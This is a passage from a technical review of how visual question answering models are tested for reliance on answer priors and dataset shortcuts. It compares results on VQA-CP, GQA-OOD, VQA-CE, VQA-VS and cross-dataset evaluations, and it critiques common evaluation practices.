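A developer could use the guesser for yes/no and number questions and an ordinary model for "other" questions, since a simple classifier can tell the three kinds apart more than 99% of the time. UpDn scores 45.96% on "other" questions when trained on those alone. Judging from the overall scores, about 29% of the test questions are yes/no questions and 15% are number questions. UpDn and the guesser together would therefore score about 57% overall, more than any method in the first table except CSS and MUTANT, even though nothing was done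 to debias UpDn.

The masked-top-answer baseline takes a trained UpDn model and always outputs its second-choice answer. This nearly doubles yes/no accuracy on the test questions, to 82.44%, but halves accuracy on the held-out training questions. Nobody would use such a model, yet its overall score on VQA-CP is higher than UpDn's.

The random-image baseline is closer to a real debiasing method. It gives the model each training question a second time, with an image from a different question, and penalizes confidence in the original answer:

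L = BCE(f(q, v), a) + λ × softmax(f(q, ṽ))ₖ

BCE is binary cross-entropy, ṽ is the random image, k is the correct answer for the original image, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty is sensible, since a model shouldn't give a high score to "white" as the color of a plate when the image shows a train. But it also lowers the scores of common training answers, which helps on VQA-CP even if the model gets no better at recognizing what is in an image.

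This baseline shows the problem with choosing settings on the test set. Increasing λ from 5 to 12 raises the overall test score by 4.2 points, so a developer looking only at that number would choose 12. But accuracy on "other" questions falls from 45.99% to 44.20%, and in-distribution accuracy falls by another five points.

Retraining a model on VQA v2 before measuring its in-distribution accuracy can also hide how much a method lowers that accuracy. With λ = 12, the model trained on VQA-CP loses 15.2 points on in-distribution yes/no questions. When Teney and colleagues retrained it on VQA v2, the loss was only 1.1 points, from 77.66% to 76.53%.

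### Looking at the wrong regions helps just as much

HINT and SCR seem less likely to depend on how the split was made, because they teach the model which image regions to use. Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2020), in *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA*, tested whether the choice of regions matters. They trained each method with the relevant regions, with reversed importance scores that favor irrelevant regions, and with random scores that either stayed fixed or changed on each pass through the data. The table gives average VQA-CP v2 test accuracy over five runs. UpDn alone scored 40.1%.

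| Method | Relevant regions | Irrelevant regions | Fixed random | Changing random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HINT | 48.2% | 48.0% | 48.1% | 48.1% |
| SCR | 49.1% | 49.2% | 49.1% | 49.2% |

The differences between the versions of each method were not statistically significant. Each version with wrong or random regions and the original were also both right or both wrong on about 90% of the questions, so they don't seem to have reached similar scores in very different ways.

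HINT raised the correlation between the model's sensitivity to image regions and human attention maps from 0.01 to 0.10, which is still very low. For 70% of HINT's correct answers and 80% of SCR's, the most influential image region was not among the three most relevant regions.

Shrestha and colleagues argue that the methods work by weakening what the model learned from the training answers. UpDn's accuracy on its own training questions fell from 84.0% to 73.9% with HINT and 75.9% with SCR. To test the explanation, they replaced the attention penalty with one that pushes the scores of all answers toward zero, including the correct one:

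L = BCE(p, a) + λ × BCE(p, 0)

This method does not use regions, but it scored 48.9% when applied to a fixed 1% of the training questions. Like HINT and SCR, it gained mostly on yes/no questions.

They also argue that a model with proper visual grounding should improve on both training and test data. That seems too strict, because in the plate example a model that follows the image instead of a useful prior loses five points in-distribution. So a moderate fall in training accuracy is compatible with better use of the image. The random-region result is much harder to reconcile with the claim that the gain came from looking at the right part of the image.

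Another cause may be that, as Teney and colleagues noticed, the questions with human attention maps have answers distributed more like those in the test set than those in the rest of the training set. Training further on these questions could help regardless of the regions. This can't be the whole explanation, because the zero-score penalty also worked on random subsets of the training data.

Reich and Schultz (2024), in *Uncovering the Full Potential of Visual Grounding Methods in VQA*, defend the general approach. They point out that the image features often omit the relevant object or describe it wrongly, so training the model to use that part of the image teaches it little. When they corrected these problems, grounding methods were much more effective. This is a reason to keep working on such methods, but it doesn't change the explanation for the earlier gains, which also appeared with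 random regions.

### Gains that survive on "other" questions

The random-image method still brings some improvement on questions where guessing doesn't help. With λ = 5, it raised UpDn's accuracy on "other" questions from 43.95% to 45.99%, but lowered in-distribution accuracy by 2.3 points. However, Teney and colleagues chose this λ because it gave the best test result on "other" questions, and tuning on test results is one of the flaws they criticize.

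Their results for models trained only on "other" questions help check it. Each cell again gives in-distribution accuracy, then VQA-CP test accuracy.

| Method | Without the method | With the method | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random images, λ = 3 | 59.14% → 45.96% | 57.60% → 47.79% | −1.5, +1.8 |
| Random images, λ = 4 | 59.14% → 45.96% | 56.89% → 47.95% | −2.3, +2.0 |
| Unshuffling | 54.74% → 43.33% | 53.98% → 48.06% | −0.8, +4.7 |
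| Gradient supervision | 54.74% → 43.33% | 56.10% → 44.70% | +1.4, +1.4 |

Every λ they tried, from 1 to 12, gave a better test score than no penalty, so the gain doesn't depend on finding the exact value, although they also used the test set to decide when to stop training. The two-point gain and two-point loss are what one might expect from a model that relies less on the prior but recognizes images no better.

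Unshuffling, which divides the training data into groups and looks for patterns that hold in all of them, gives a larger gain with a smaller loss. Gradient supervision, which trains on pairs of similar examples with different answers, gains only 1.4 points on the test. But it also improves in-distribution accuracy, which would fall if the model were simply avoiding common answers. Of these results, this is the best evidence that a model is using the image better, though a difference this small should be confirmed over several training runs.

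### Does CF-VQA's small drop survive a test without retraining?

Agrawal and colleagues (2022) compared CF-VQA with two larger transformer models, ViLBERT and ALBEF, mostly in pretrained versions. CF-VQA scored 63.5% on VQA v2 and 53.6% on VQA-CP, a drop of 9.9 points. (Their table has these two scores in the wrong columns.) The transformers' scores dropped by 21.8 to 25.6 points. Agrawal and colleagues conclude that a method designed to address the bias helps more than the transformer architecture or more pretraining.

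The 63.5% comes from a copy of CF-VQA retrained on v2, so the drop is open to the retraining objection. Niu and colleagues also tested the models they had trained on VQA-CP on held-out questions with the same answer prior as the training data, which makes it possible to check:

| Version | Questions | Retrained, VQA v2 | Held-out VQA-CP | VQA-CP test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SUM | All | 63.54% | 60.29% | 53.55% |
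| SUM | Yes/no | 82.51% | 66.32% | 91.15% |
| SUM | Number | 43.96% | 47.48% | 13.03% |
| SUM | Other | 54.30% | 57.96% | 44.97% |
| HM | All | 63.73% | 65.47% | 49.74% |
| HM | Yes/no | 82.15% | 79.09% | 74.81% |
| HM | Number | 44.29% | 45.86% | 18.46% |
| HM | Other | 54.86% | 57.86% | 45.19% |

When the same trained model answers both sets of questions, SUM, the version in Agrawal and colleagues' comparison, gains 25 points on yes/no questions but loses 34 points on number questions and 13 points on "other" questions. The average drop is only 6.7 points, but because it combines these opposite changes, it supports the defense less than it first seems to.

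SUM's in-distribution yes/no score is 66.32%, lower than the 70.10% that Teney and colleagues' random guesser scored on similar held-out questions. This weakness is not visible in the retrained copy's score of 82.51%. SUM does 25 points better when the common answers change, which should not happen if it had simply learned to use the image. It has probably learned to prefer answers that were rare in training, as its formula allows.

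HM's results are better evidence for the method, despite its lower test score. It answers 79.09% of yes/no questions correctly in-distribution, about the same as UpDn in Teney and colleagues' test, and still gets 74.81% on the changed answers. Its overall accuracy drops 15.7 points, compared with 25.9 for UpDn. On "other" questions, however, HM drops 12.7 points and UpDn 11.7, so the improvement seems limited mainly to yes/no questions.

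The comparison with transformers is also weaker evidence about pretraining than it seems. UpDn without a debiasing method drops 23.7 points from v2 to VQA-CP, about as much as the transformers. Pretraining didn't remove the problem, but testing CF-VQA directly would require comparing the same transformer with and without it on held-out and changed answers.

Gokhale and colleagues trained MUTANT with LXMERT on VQA-CP, where it scored 69.52%, and then tested it without retraining on the official VQA v2 test, where it scored 67.63%. This is good evidence that it had not simply reversed the prior, since a reversed prior would lower accuracy on many ordinary questions. But on number questions it scored 67.17% in VQA-CP and only 50.76% in v2, where even LXMERT trained on v2 reached just 56.85%. Either the number questions in the VQA-CP test are easier, or part of the score comes from their unusual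 answer distribution. A held-out part of the VQA-CP training set would be a stricter check, because its answers are less balanced than those in the official v2 test.

### Running or reading such a test

The 2025 survey *The Artificial Intelligence Cognitive Examination* states that drops on VQA-CP directly reveal how much a model has learned shortcuts. A large drop is good evidence that an ordinary model has learned them, especially if the same trained model answers both sets of questions. A small drop is much weaker evidence that a model has not. Masking UpDn's top answer raises its score on the changed answers by 9.7 points, but the shortcuts it has learned are exactly the same.

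A tester can avoid most of these problems with the following procedure, which extends the recommendations of Teney and colleagues:

1. Before training, set aside 8,000 random questions from the VQA-CP training set. For a sample this size, the margin of error is about one percentage point, or one and a half if only half of the questions are "other" questions.
2. Train the model once on the rest, and test that same model on the held-out questions and on the VQA-CP test set. A copy retrained on VQA v2 is useful for comparison with older papers, but it doesn't replace the held-out score.
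3. Report yes/no, number and "other" questions separately, and base the main conclusion on "other" questions. Training on these alone is also acceptable and takes about half as long.
4. Choose all settings without the test set, including when to stop training. In-distribution accuracy can't be the only criterion, because it will usually favor no debiasing at all. One solution is to decide in advance how much in-distribution accuracy the method may cost. With a limit of two points, a tester would have chosen λ = 3 for the random-image method on "other" questions and still gained 1.8 points. Another is to make a second changed-answer split within the training data.
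5. Include the inverted random guesser, a carefully tuned ordinary model, and a version of the method without its supposed active ingredient. For an attention method, that means random regions.
6. Repeat the training with several random seeds and report the average and the spread. Over five runs, RUBi's overall accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.51 points, compared with 0.07 for its base model, so the spread of the base model alone would give a false sense of precision.

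Many published results have no held-out score, but a reader can still compare a method's "other" score with that of the same base model in the same paper. The choice of baseline matters. CF-VQA scored 44.97% on "other" questions, about three points above Niu and colleagues' own UpDn (41.72%) but about one point below the UpDn figure they took from earlier research (46.05%).

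## Testing rare answers and counterexamples without retraining

Testing a model on VQA-CP requires training a new copy of it on an unusual training set, which favors methods that work against common answers. Another approach is to keep the ordinary training set and select the test questions on which a guess based on that set would be wrong. A tester can then use the answers an existing model has already given to compare its accuracy on those questions with its accuracy on the rest.

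### GQA-OOD: answers that are rare for their question

Kervadec, Antipov and colleagues (2020), in *Roses are Red, Violets are Blue... But Should VQA expect Them To?*, built GQA-OOD from GQA, a dataset of automatically generated questions about real photographs. GQA labels each question with a local group, defined by what the question asks for and the object it is about. Questions about the color of roses and the color of violets are in separate groups, so "red" can be a common answer for roses but a rare one for violets. VQA-CP can't make this distinction because it puts both kinds of question under "what color is the".

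The selection has three steps:

1. **Group the questions** by local group.
2. **Keep the imbalanced groups.** If a group has d different answers with shares pᵢ, its normalized entropy is ē = −Σᵢ pᵢ log pᵢ / log d. This is 1 when all answers are equally common and close to 0 when one answer is nearly always correct. Only groups below 0.9 stay in the test.
3. **Divide the answers.** An answer belongs to the tail if it occurs at most α times as often as the average answer in its group, with α = 1.2. The other answers form the head.

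Suppose a group of 80 questions about objects on walls has the answers "painting" (40 times), "picture" (30), "clock" (6) and "star" (4). The entropy is 1.06 and log 4 is 1.39, so the normalized entropy is 0.76 and the group stays in. The average count is 20, which puts the threshold at 24. "Clock" and "star" are therefore tail answers, and their 10 questions are tail questions. With α = 0.25, the threshold would be 5 and only "star" would remain a tail answer.

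The validation split of GQA-OOD has 51,045 questions, 17,163 of them in the tail. The test split, called testdev, has only 2,796, with 1,063 in the tail, so the margin of error for tail accuracy is about three points. Its question groups also average only six questions each, so an answer may count as rare partly by chance.

These are the testdev results. MCAN and BAN are attention-based models without large-scale pretraining, and MMN is a modular one.

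| Model | All | Tail | Head |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most frequent training answer | 21.6% | 17.8% | 24.1% |
| Question-only network | 30.7% | 24.0% | 34.8% |
| UpDn | 46.4% | 42.1% | 49.1% |
| MCAN | 50.8% | 46.5% | 53.4% |
| BAN | 50.2% | 47.2% | 51.9% |
| MMN | 52.7% | 48.0% | 55.5% |
| LXMERT | 54.6% | 49.8% | 57.7% |

Every model does worse on tail questions than on head questions, but the gap in accuracy is a poor measure on its own. The baseline that always gives the most frequent answer has a gap of only 6.3 points, smaller than LXMERT's 7.9, because it is also bad at head questions. Kervadec and colleagues divide the gap by tail accuracy, which gives 35.4% for this baseline and 15.9% for LXMERT. Reporting both head and tail accuracy is simplest.

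The gap also depends on the threshold α. When Kervadec and colleagues lowered α so that only the rarest answers counted as tail answers, the ordinary models' tail accuracy fell to about 30 points below their overall accuracy. LXMERT gave a head answer to 25% of the tail questions at α = 1.2 and to 42% at α = 0.3. A curve over several values of α is therefore more informative than a single tail score.

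To check whether tail accuracy responds to skewed training data, UpDn was trained on two versions of GQA, the usual balanced one and the raw one, in which common answers dominate more. Overall validation accuracy was only slightly lower with the raw version, at 59.8% compared with 60.7%. The difference was larger on the tails. Accuracy fell from 45.4% to 41.9% on the widest of three tails and from 24.6% to 18.3% on the narrowest.

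### A model with perfect object labels

One model in the same study was almost as accurate on rare answers as on common ones. It received GQA's own annotations instead of an image. These list each object with its name, attributes and relations to other objects. The model's curve stayed nearly flat as α fell.

In *How Transferable are Reasoning Patterns in VQA?*, Kervadec, Jaunet and colleagues (2021) argue that models rely on frequent answers mainly because of poor vision. Object detectors often miss or mislabel the object a question is about, and then the model can only guess. This agrees with the earlier plate example, in which imperfect visual evidence made "white" the better answer every time. If the evidence were always right, the model would gain nothing in training by ignoring it.

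However, GQA's questions come from the same annotations that this model receives, so for "What color is the rose?", its input already contains the word "red". The flat curve is good evidence that vision is part of the cause, but it doesn't show how much a better image encoder would help, since an encoder has to work out the color from pixels.

In the same follow-up, Kervadec and colleagues initialized an ordinary model with the weights of the model with perfect labels, then trained it on detector output. Tail accuracy rose from 42.9% to 48.5%, which they take as a sign that the model depends less on biases in the data. But head accuracy rose slightly more, from 49.5% to 55.5%, so the gap between the two did not shrink.

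### VQA-CE: questions on which simple rules fail

GQA-OOD looks for shortcuts only in the question. *Beyond Question-Based Biases* introduced a test that also covers shortcuts involving objects in the image, VQA-CE (CE stands for "counterexamples"), based on VQA v2. The researchers first searched the training set for rules that predict the answer:

1. **List the contents of each training example.** The list has the words in the question, the objects that a detector found in the image, and the answer. There are about 13,000 possible words, 1,600 object labels and 3,000 answers.
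2. **Find combinations that recur** in about eight or more examples.
3. **Turn them into rules.** "What", "sport", a racket and "tennis" become the rule that "what", "sport" and a racket give "tennis". A rule's confidence is the share of matching training examples for which its answer is correct. Rules below 30% drop out.
4. **Remove redundant rules.** If two rules have the same conditions, only the one with the higher confidence stays. A rule with additional conditions drops out if it gives the same answer with lower confidence.

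This produced about 1.12 million rules. About 50,000 use only words, 77,000 use only objects, and the rest, about 90%, use both. The tennis rule is right for 98.05% of the 667 training examples it matches and 98.97% of the 291 validation examples it matches. One exception is the question "What sport field is in the background?", asked about a picture with a racket in it, where the correct answer is "soccer".

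The rules divide the 214,354 validation questions into three groups. The 63,298 counterexamples are questions for which every matching rule gives a wrong answer. The 147,681 easy questions have at least one matching rule that gives the right answer. The remaining 3,375 questions match no rule, and the test leaves them out. The test can be run on any model trained on the ordinary v2 training set, unless the model was also trained on the validation set.

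| Predictor | Overall | Counterexamples | Easy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules alone | 42.26% | 0.00% | 61.13% |
| Question-only network | 44.12% | 11.59% | 58.61% |
| SAN | 55.61% | 26.64% | 68.45% |
| UpDn | 63.52% | 33.91% | 76.69% |
| BLOCK | 63.89% | 32.91% | 77.65% |
| ViLBERT (pretrained) | 67.77% | 39.24% | 80.50% |

The first row shows the results of choosing answers by a vote of the matching rules, weighted by their confidence. This crude method does almost as well overall as a question-only network. On the VQA-CP v2 test set, it scores 22.64%, compared with 15.95% for the network, so some shortcuts still work there after the usual answers have changed.

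The test can reveal differences between models with similar overall scores. BLOCK combines image and question in a more elaborate way than UpDn and scores 0.37 points higher overall. This gain comes from the easy questions, because BLOCK scores a point lower on the counterexamples. ViLBERT scores higher on both the easy questions and the counterexamples.

Part of the drop on counterexamples comes from the mix of questions. Most yes/no questions are in the easy group, because a question needs only one correct rule among many to count as easy. The counterexamples therefore contain more open questions, which are harder for any model. The mix can't explain the whole drop, because on Teney and colleagues' held-out questions, UpDn scored 55.66% on "other" questions and 49.59% on number questions, both well above its 33.91% on counterexamples.

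The rules can also show which shortcuts a particular model may have learned. One rule answers "skateboarding" when the question contains "sport", "this" and "what" and the detector has found a skateboard. It matches 31 validation questions and is wrong for four of them. UpDn and ViLBERT both answered "skateboarding" to all 31, including those four, while the question-only network never did, which fits a shortcut that depends on the image. But the researchers searched a very large number of rules for those that agreed best with the models, and most of their examples have only one or two exceptions, so some of the agreement may be coincidence.

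A more recent generative model loses much less accuracy. In *FRAMES-VQA*, Huang, Maneechotesuwan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned PaliGemma-3B, a 3-billion-parameter vision-language model from Google, on VQA v2. It scored 86.29% on the validation set and 71.73% on the counterexamples, a drop of about 15 points, compared with 30 for UpDn. Without fine-tuning, it scored 54.42% and 30.68%. They chose the version of the fine-tuned model with the highest accuracy on the full validation set, which includes the counterexamples, so its scores may be slightly too high.

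Huang and colleagues also report 86.21% on the VQA-CP test set for the same trained model. This score is weak evidence of how well the model handles changed priors, because the model had trained on most of those questions in v2.

### VQA-VS: nine kinds of shortcut

VQA-CE gives a single score for all its rules, which doesn't show what kind of shortcut a model relies on. Si and colleagues built VQA-VS ("varying shortcuts") to test different kinds of shortcut separately. They merged the training and validation sets of VQA v2 and split them at random into 70% for training, 5% for validation and 25% for testing. A tester therefore has to train a model once on the new training set, and can then run the same model on an in-distribution test with 164,264 questions and nine tests with rare answers.

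Each of the nine tests groups the questions differently, by question type, by a keyword from the rest of the question, by an object in the image, or by a combination of these. "What color is the banana?" belongs to the group "what color" in one test and to the group "banana" in another. Each test then selects rare answers the way GQA-OOD does, with the same thresholds of 0.9 and 1.2.

Si and colleagues choose as the keyword the question word with the highest pointwise mutual information with the correct answer, the measure that Qu and Xie applied to captions. They choose the object in the same way. Because the choice depends on the correct answer, a question whose answer is unusual for one word but common for another joins the second word's group, where the answer may not be rare. The keyword tests may therefore miss some misleading words.

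| Test questions with rare answers for | UpDn | UpDn with Learned-Mixin+H | LXMERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question type | 32.43% | 33.36% | 36.46% |
| Keyword | 45.10% | 43.97% | 51.95% |
| Two keywords | 56.06% | 54.76% | 64.17% |
| Question type and keyword | 55.29% | 53.23% | 63.22% |
| Object | 33.39% | 33.72% | 37.69% |
| Two objects | 41.31% | 41.39% | 46.40% |
| Question type and object | 46.45% | 46.15% | 53.54% |
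| Keyword and object | 54.29% | 51.14% | 62.46% |
| Question type, keyword and object | 56.92% | 54.97% | 67.44% |
| Average of the nine | 46.80% | 45.85% | 53.70% |
| In-distribution test | 65.20% | 56.89% | 72.21% |

Both UpDn and LXMERT lose the most accuracy on questions whose answers are rare for the question type or object. About 79% of the questions in the question-type test are also in the object test, so low scores on both are only partly independent evidence.

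LXMERT does better than UpDn on every test, which Si and colleagues attribute to better representations from pretraining. It may also do better because some of the questions were in its pretraining data. Si and colleagues used publicly released weights, and pretraining of this kind often includes VQA v2 questions. Kervadec and colleagues had a similar problem with GQA and removed the overlapping examples before pretraining their own LXMERT.

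In another experiment, Si and colleagues varied the share of common answers in the training data without changing its size. UpDn's accuracy on rare answers fell substantially as that share rose, but its accuracy on common answers hardly improved after the share reached 30%. This is more direct evidence than a gap between two sets of test questions, because only the training data changed.

### Debiasing methods on these tests

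The methods that had raised accuracy on VQA-CP mostly failed on the new tests. On GQA-OOD, the three that Kervadec and colleagues tried with UpDn all lowered accuracy on both tail and head questions:

| Method | Tail | Head |
|---|---|---|
| UpDn alone | 42.1% | 49.1% |
| RUBi | 35.7% | 40.8% |
| RUBi, question-only branch kept for the test | 42.1% | 49.4% |
| Learned-Mixin | 32.2% | 35.9% |
| Product of experts | 30.8% | 34.5% |

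Learned-Mixin lost 9.9 points on rare answers in GQA, although Kervadec and colleagues list it with 52.0% on VQA-CP, against 40.1% for UpDn. The VQA-CP score matches Learned-Mixin+H, the version with an entropy penalty, while the GQA version omits the penalty because it lowered accuracy there. Even without the penalty, Learned-Mixin had reached 48.78% on VQA-CP, which is still above UpDn.

The methods narrowed the gap between head and tail, for example from 7.0 to 3.7 points with Learned-Mixin, by losing more accuracy on common answers than on rare ones. One reason for the large losses may be that Learned-Mixin and the product of experts here used the priors of GQA's local groups, which are much narrower than question types. The priors of narrower groups contain more useful information, so training a model not to rely on them may reduce accuracy more.

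*Beyond Question-Based Biases* compares methods with UpDn on VQA-CE. The first column gives each method's accuracy on VQA-CP v2, where UpDn alone scores 39.74%. The other columns give the change from UpDn on VQA-CE in percentage points.

| Method | VQA-CP v2 | VQA v2 overall | Counterexamples | Easy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RUBi | 44.23% | −1.64 | −1.66 | −1.66 |
| Zero-score penalty | 48.50% | −0.56 | −0.65 | −0.51 |
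| Learned-Mixin+H | 52.05% | −2.37 | +0.35 | −3.57 |
| Learned-Mixin+H with CSS | 58.95% | −9.97 | +0.45 | −14.61 |
| Random images | 55.37% | −0.18 | +0.50 | −0.48 |
| LfF | 39.49% | +0.05 | +0.36 | −0.09 |

CSS with Learned-Mixin+H gained 19 points on VQA-CP but only 0.45 on the counterexamples, and it lost almost 10 points overall. LfF, a general method not designed for VQA-CP, did not improve accuracy on it but had one of the better results on the counterexamples. All the gains on the counterexamples are half a point or less, and the comparison includes no repeated training runs. RUBi's accuracy on VQA-CP varied by about half a point from run to run, so gains this small could be due to chance.

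The result for CSS also depends on the object detector. When the researchers repeated the analysis with COCO's human-annotated object labels, CSS's gain of 0.45 points became a loss of 0.50. Learned-Mixin+H gained only 0.05, while LfF and the random-image method still gained 0.41 and 0.36.

On VQA-VS, Learned-Mixin+H helps slightly on the question-type test and the two tests that use only objects, and lowers accuracy on the other six. Si and colleagues also tried a variant that takes its prior from a question-only network instead of the answer counts per question type. This variant improved accuracy on the keyword tests by up to 0.8 points but lowered it by a point on the question-type test. Each version seems to help mainly with the shortcuts that its prior captures, so it is of limited use to a developer who doesn't know which shortcuts a model has learned.

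LPF reduces how much a model learns from common examples, and a setting controls how strongly it does so. Moving from the weaker to the stronger of two settings raised UpDn's accuracy on VQA-CP from 52.07% to 55.67% but lowered its average on the nine tests from 45.03% to 43.31%. UpDn without LPF averaged 46.80% on them. A developer who chose the setting by VQA-CP accuracy would have picked the one that did worse on the nine tests.

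### Which validation questions to use

Whether a method seems to work can depend on the validation data. SSL is a debiasing method that trains the model with mismatched pairs of images and questions. When Si and colleagues used the nine tests themselves to decide when to stop training, SSL averaged 47.32% and UpDn alone 47.08%. With separate validation questions selected for rare answers in the same way, the averages were 47.22% and 46.96%. With in-distribution validation questions, they were 45.62% and 46.80%. So SSL was better than UpDn only when it was tuned on rare answers.

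GQA-OOD has a separate set of rare-answer questions for validation, which Kervadec and colleagues present as an advantage over VQA-CP. Si and colleagues disagree, because in real use a developer wouldn't know in advance how the data will differ. Tuning on either rare-answer or ordinary questions is legitimate as long as the final test questions are separate. Researchers should report which they used, because tuning on rare answers shows how well a method can do when the developer expects them, while tuning on ordinary questions shows how well it does when the change is unexpected.

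### Averaging over question categories and answers

A tester can also keep every test question and change how much each one counts. For TDIUC, their dataset with 12 question categories, Kafle and Kanan first compute the accuracy Aₜ for each category t and then average over the T categories in two ways:

arithmetic mean-per-type = (1/T) Σₜ Aₜ

harmonic mean-per-type = T / Σₜ (1/Aₜ)

If a model scores 90% in one category and 10% in another, the arithmetic mean is 50% and the harmonic mean is 18%. A high harmonic mean therefore requires a reasonable score in every category. Either mean can also use the normalized accuracies described earlier, in which each distinct answer within a category counts equally.

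| Model | Ordinary accuracy | Arithmetic mean | Harmonic mean | Normalized arithmetic mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question-only classifier | 62.74% | 39.31% | 25.93% | 21.46% |
| Simple four-layer network | 81.07% | 60.87% | 42.80% | 31.36% |
| MCB without attention | 79.20% | 65.75% | 58.03% | 39.81% |

The simple network beats MCB in ordinary accuracy but loses on all the other measures. It does very well on questions about whether an object is present and on "absurd" questions, which ask about objects that are not in the image and whose correct answer is always "does not apply". These two categories make up 62% of the dataset.

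The absurd questions also show how accuracy on a selected set of questions can mislead. The question-only classifier answers 96.71% of them correctly without seeing any image, but only 6.77% when the same questions appear with images for which they make sense. MCB with attention scores 84.82% on the absurd questions and 68.83% on their sensible counterparts. A tester needs to measure accuracy on both sets, because a model can do well on one of them by always treating such questions as absurd, or on the other by always treating them as sensible.

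Like the normalized accuracies, these averages give small groups a lot of weight. TDIUC has 657,134 questions about the presence of objects but only 521 about what objects are used for, and each category counts for a twelfth of the mean.

### Are the selected questions harder for people too?

A low score on selected questions may reflect a shortcut, but the questions could also be difficult or have wrong answers on record. Selecting exceptions to a rule increases the share of wrong answers. Suppose 1,000 questions match the tennis rule, and the true answer is "tennis" for 970 of them. If annotators give a wrong answer to 1% of all questions, about 10 of the 970 will have some other answer on record. The test will then include about 40 apparent exceptions, about a quarter of which are labeling errors.

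*Beyond Question-Based Biases* reports that the researchers checked counterexamples and found only a minority ambiguous or wrongly annotated, but it gives no number. Some counterexamples instead come from object detector errors. In one, the detector had labeled a scooter as a skateboard, so the skateboarding rule should not have applied. UpDn and ViLBERT also get their image information from an object detector, so they may fail on such questions because of poor recognition rather than a shortcut. UpDn's accuracy on the counterexamples was 37.77% with human object labels and 33.91% with detector labels, although the two sets contain partly different questions.

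GQA-OOD selects its questions without a detector, but the questions follow templates and use a limited vocabulary that covers 70% of the answers in VQA v2. Kervadec and colleagues accept this in return for better control over the data. Results from the model with perfect object labels can't rule out bad annotations, though they might seem to show that the rare-answer questions are no harder than the others. If an annotator labeled a brown shirt "blue", that error would appear in both the question's correct answer and the model's input, and only someone looking at the picture would notice it.

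For VQA-CE, a tester can estimate human accuracy without collecting new data, because each question already has ten human answers. The tester scores each annotator's answer against the other nine, then averages the results separately for counterexamples and easy questions of the same kind. If people also do much worse on the counterexamples, part of the model's drop probably comes from ambiguous questions or inconsistent answers. GQA has only one answer per question, so the same check would require people to answer a sample of head and tail questions.

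## Testing on a different dataset and scoring answers that are worded differently

The tests described so far select or rearrange questions within one dataset, so a model trained on VQA v2 is still tested on everyday photographs and the same style of question. If a blind person photographs a tin and asks what is in it, the image and the question are both unfamiliar in kind, and the correct answer may never have appeared in training. A tester can measure the combined effect of these differences by training a model on one dataset and testing it on another. Scoring then needs more care, because the model may give a correct answer in words that the second dataset's annotators didn't use.

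### Four datasets, each used for training and testing

In their 2022 study, Agrawal and colleagues fine-tuned (trained further) ViLBERT and ALBEF on VQA v2, GQA, Visual Genome or VizWiz. They then tested every version on all four datasets without adapting it to the new one. Both models had a classification version and a generative version. These are the results for generative ALBEF after pretraining on 14 million images with captions:

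| Trained on | VQA v2 | GQA | Visual Genome | VizWiz |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VQA v2 | 72.1% | 50.1% | 39.2% | 19.8% |
| GQA | 50.3% | 64.2% | 22.8% | 12.5% |
| Visual Genome | 33.4% | 23.6% | 44.6% | 12.3% |
| VizWiz | 34.4% | 22.8% | 9.1% | 47.1% |

Scores are best compared within a column, where the test questions stay the same and only the training data differ. The model trained on VQA v2 scores 33 points lower on Visual Genome than on VQA v2, but only 5.3 of those points come from training on the other dataset, since a model trained on Visual Genome itself reaches only 44.6% there. This 5.3-point drop is the smallest in the table. Most of the 33 points come from Visual Genome being a harder test, partly because it accepts only one answer per question.

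Agrawal and colleagues conclude that the drops are largest on VizWiz. This is true if, for each test dataset, we count only the best model trained on a different dataset. That model loses 27.3 points on VizWiz, 21.8 on VQA v2, 14.1 on GQA and 5.3 on Visual Genome. But the largest single drop is on GQA, where the model trained on VizWiz loses 41.4 points.

VQA v2 was the best training set for all three of the other tests. Agrawal and colleagues suspect that this is because it is more diverse. Size can't explain it, since the Visual Genome training set has about twice as many questions. VQA v2 also shares some photographs with Visual Genome, which may have helped on the Visual Genome test.

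Pretraining on captioned images helped slightly in almost every combination. With 4 million images, the median gain for ALBEF was 4.9 points for the generative version and 1.9 for the classification version. Expanding to 14 million images added only 0.6 and 0.1 points, respectively. Pretraining helped least when models were tested on VizWiz. The pretraining data included COCO and Visual Genome, which supplied the photographs for the other three tests, so some of the gain on those tests may come from familiar images.

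### Keeping only the answers that both datasets share

Some of these drops must come from answers that are missing or rare in the training data. To remove that cause, Agrawal and colleagues kept only the test questions whose answers were on both datasets' answer lists. They then compared the model trained on the test dataset with one trained on a different dataset. Each cell below gives generative ALBEF's drop in points, first on all questions and then on the shared-answer questions.

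| Trained on | VQA v2 | GQA | Visual Genome | VizWiz |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VQA v2 | – | 14.1 → 14.1 | 5.3 → 5.4 | 27.3 → 23.9 |
| GQA | 21.8 → 15.1 | – | 21.8 → 14.3 | 34.6 → 30.4 |
| Visual Genome | 38.7 → 9.6 | 40.6 → 18.4 | – | 34.9 → 28.4 |
| VizWiz | 37.7 → 35.0 | 41.4 → 39.4 | 35.4 → 45.1 | – |

The control matters most for the model trained on Visual Genome, whose drop on VQA v2 shrinks from 38.7 to 9.6 points. Visual Genome has no yes/no questions, so the control presumably removes nearly all such questions from the VQA v2 test. The control makes almost no difference when the model trained on VQA v2 is tested on GQA and Visual Genome.

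For the classification versions, the control leaves only questions whose correct answer both classifiers can output. The ALBEF classifier trained on VQA v2 still scored 51.1% on GQA, compared with 63.2% for the one trained on GQA. Across all four model versions and 12 pairs of datasets, the remaining drop was at least 5.4 points. A missing answer can't have caused any of these errors, so the answer list is only part of the problem, as the gap between the classifiers' scores and their ceilings already suggested.

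An answer on the list can still be rare in the training data. The link between relative rarity and lost accuracy, described earlier for one pair of datasets, held for all 12 pairs with generative ALBEF. But the rank correlation ranged from 0.13 to 0.55, so frequency probably explains some of the remaining drop and leaves much of it unexplained.

### What else goes wrong

To look for other causes, Agrawal and colleagues took the 30 answers that contributed most to each drop and read a random sample of 20 errors. They included only answers that occurred in both training and test data.

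Some errors reflect which answers were common in the training data. ViLBERT trained on VQA v2 often answered "2" on Visual Genome when the correct answer was "1". After training on Visual Genome, it answered "helmet" when asked what a skateboarder was wearing for protection, although the skateboarder wasn't wearing one. The clearest example is ViLBERT trained on VizWiz, which answered "unanswerable" or "unsuitable" to 65% of Visual Genome questions, all of which should have an answer.

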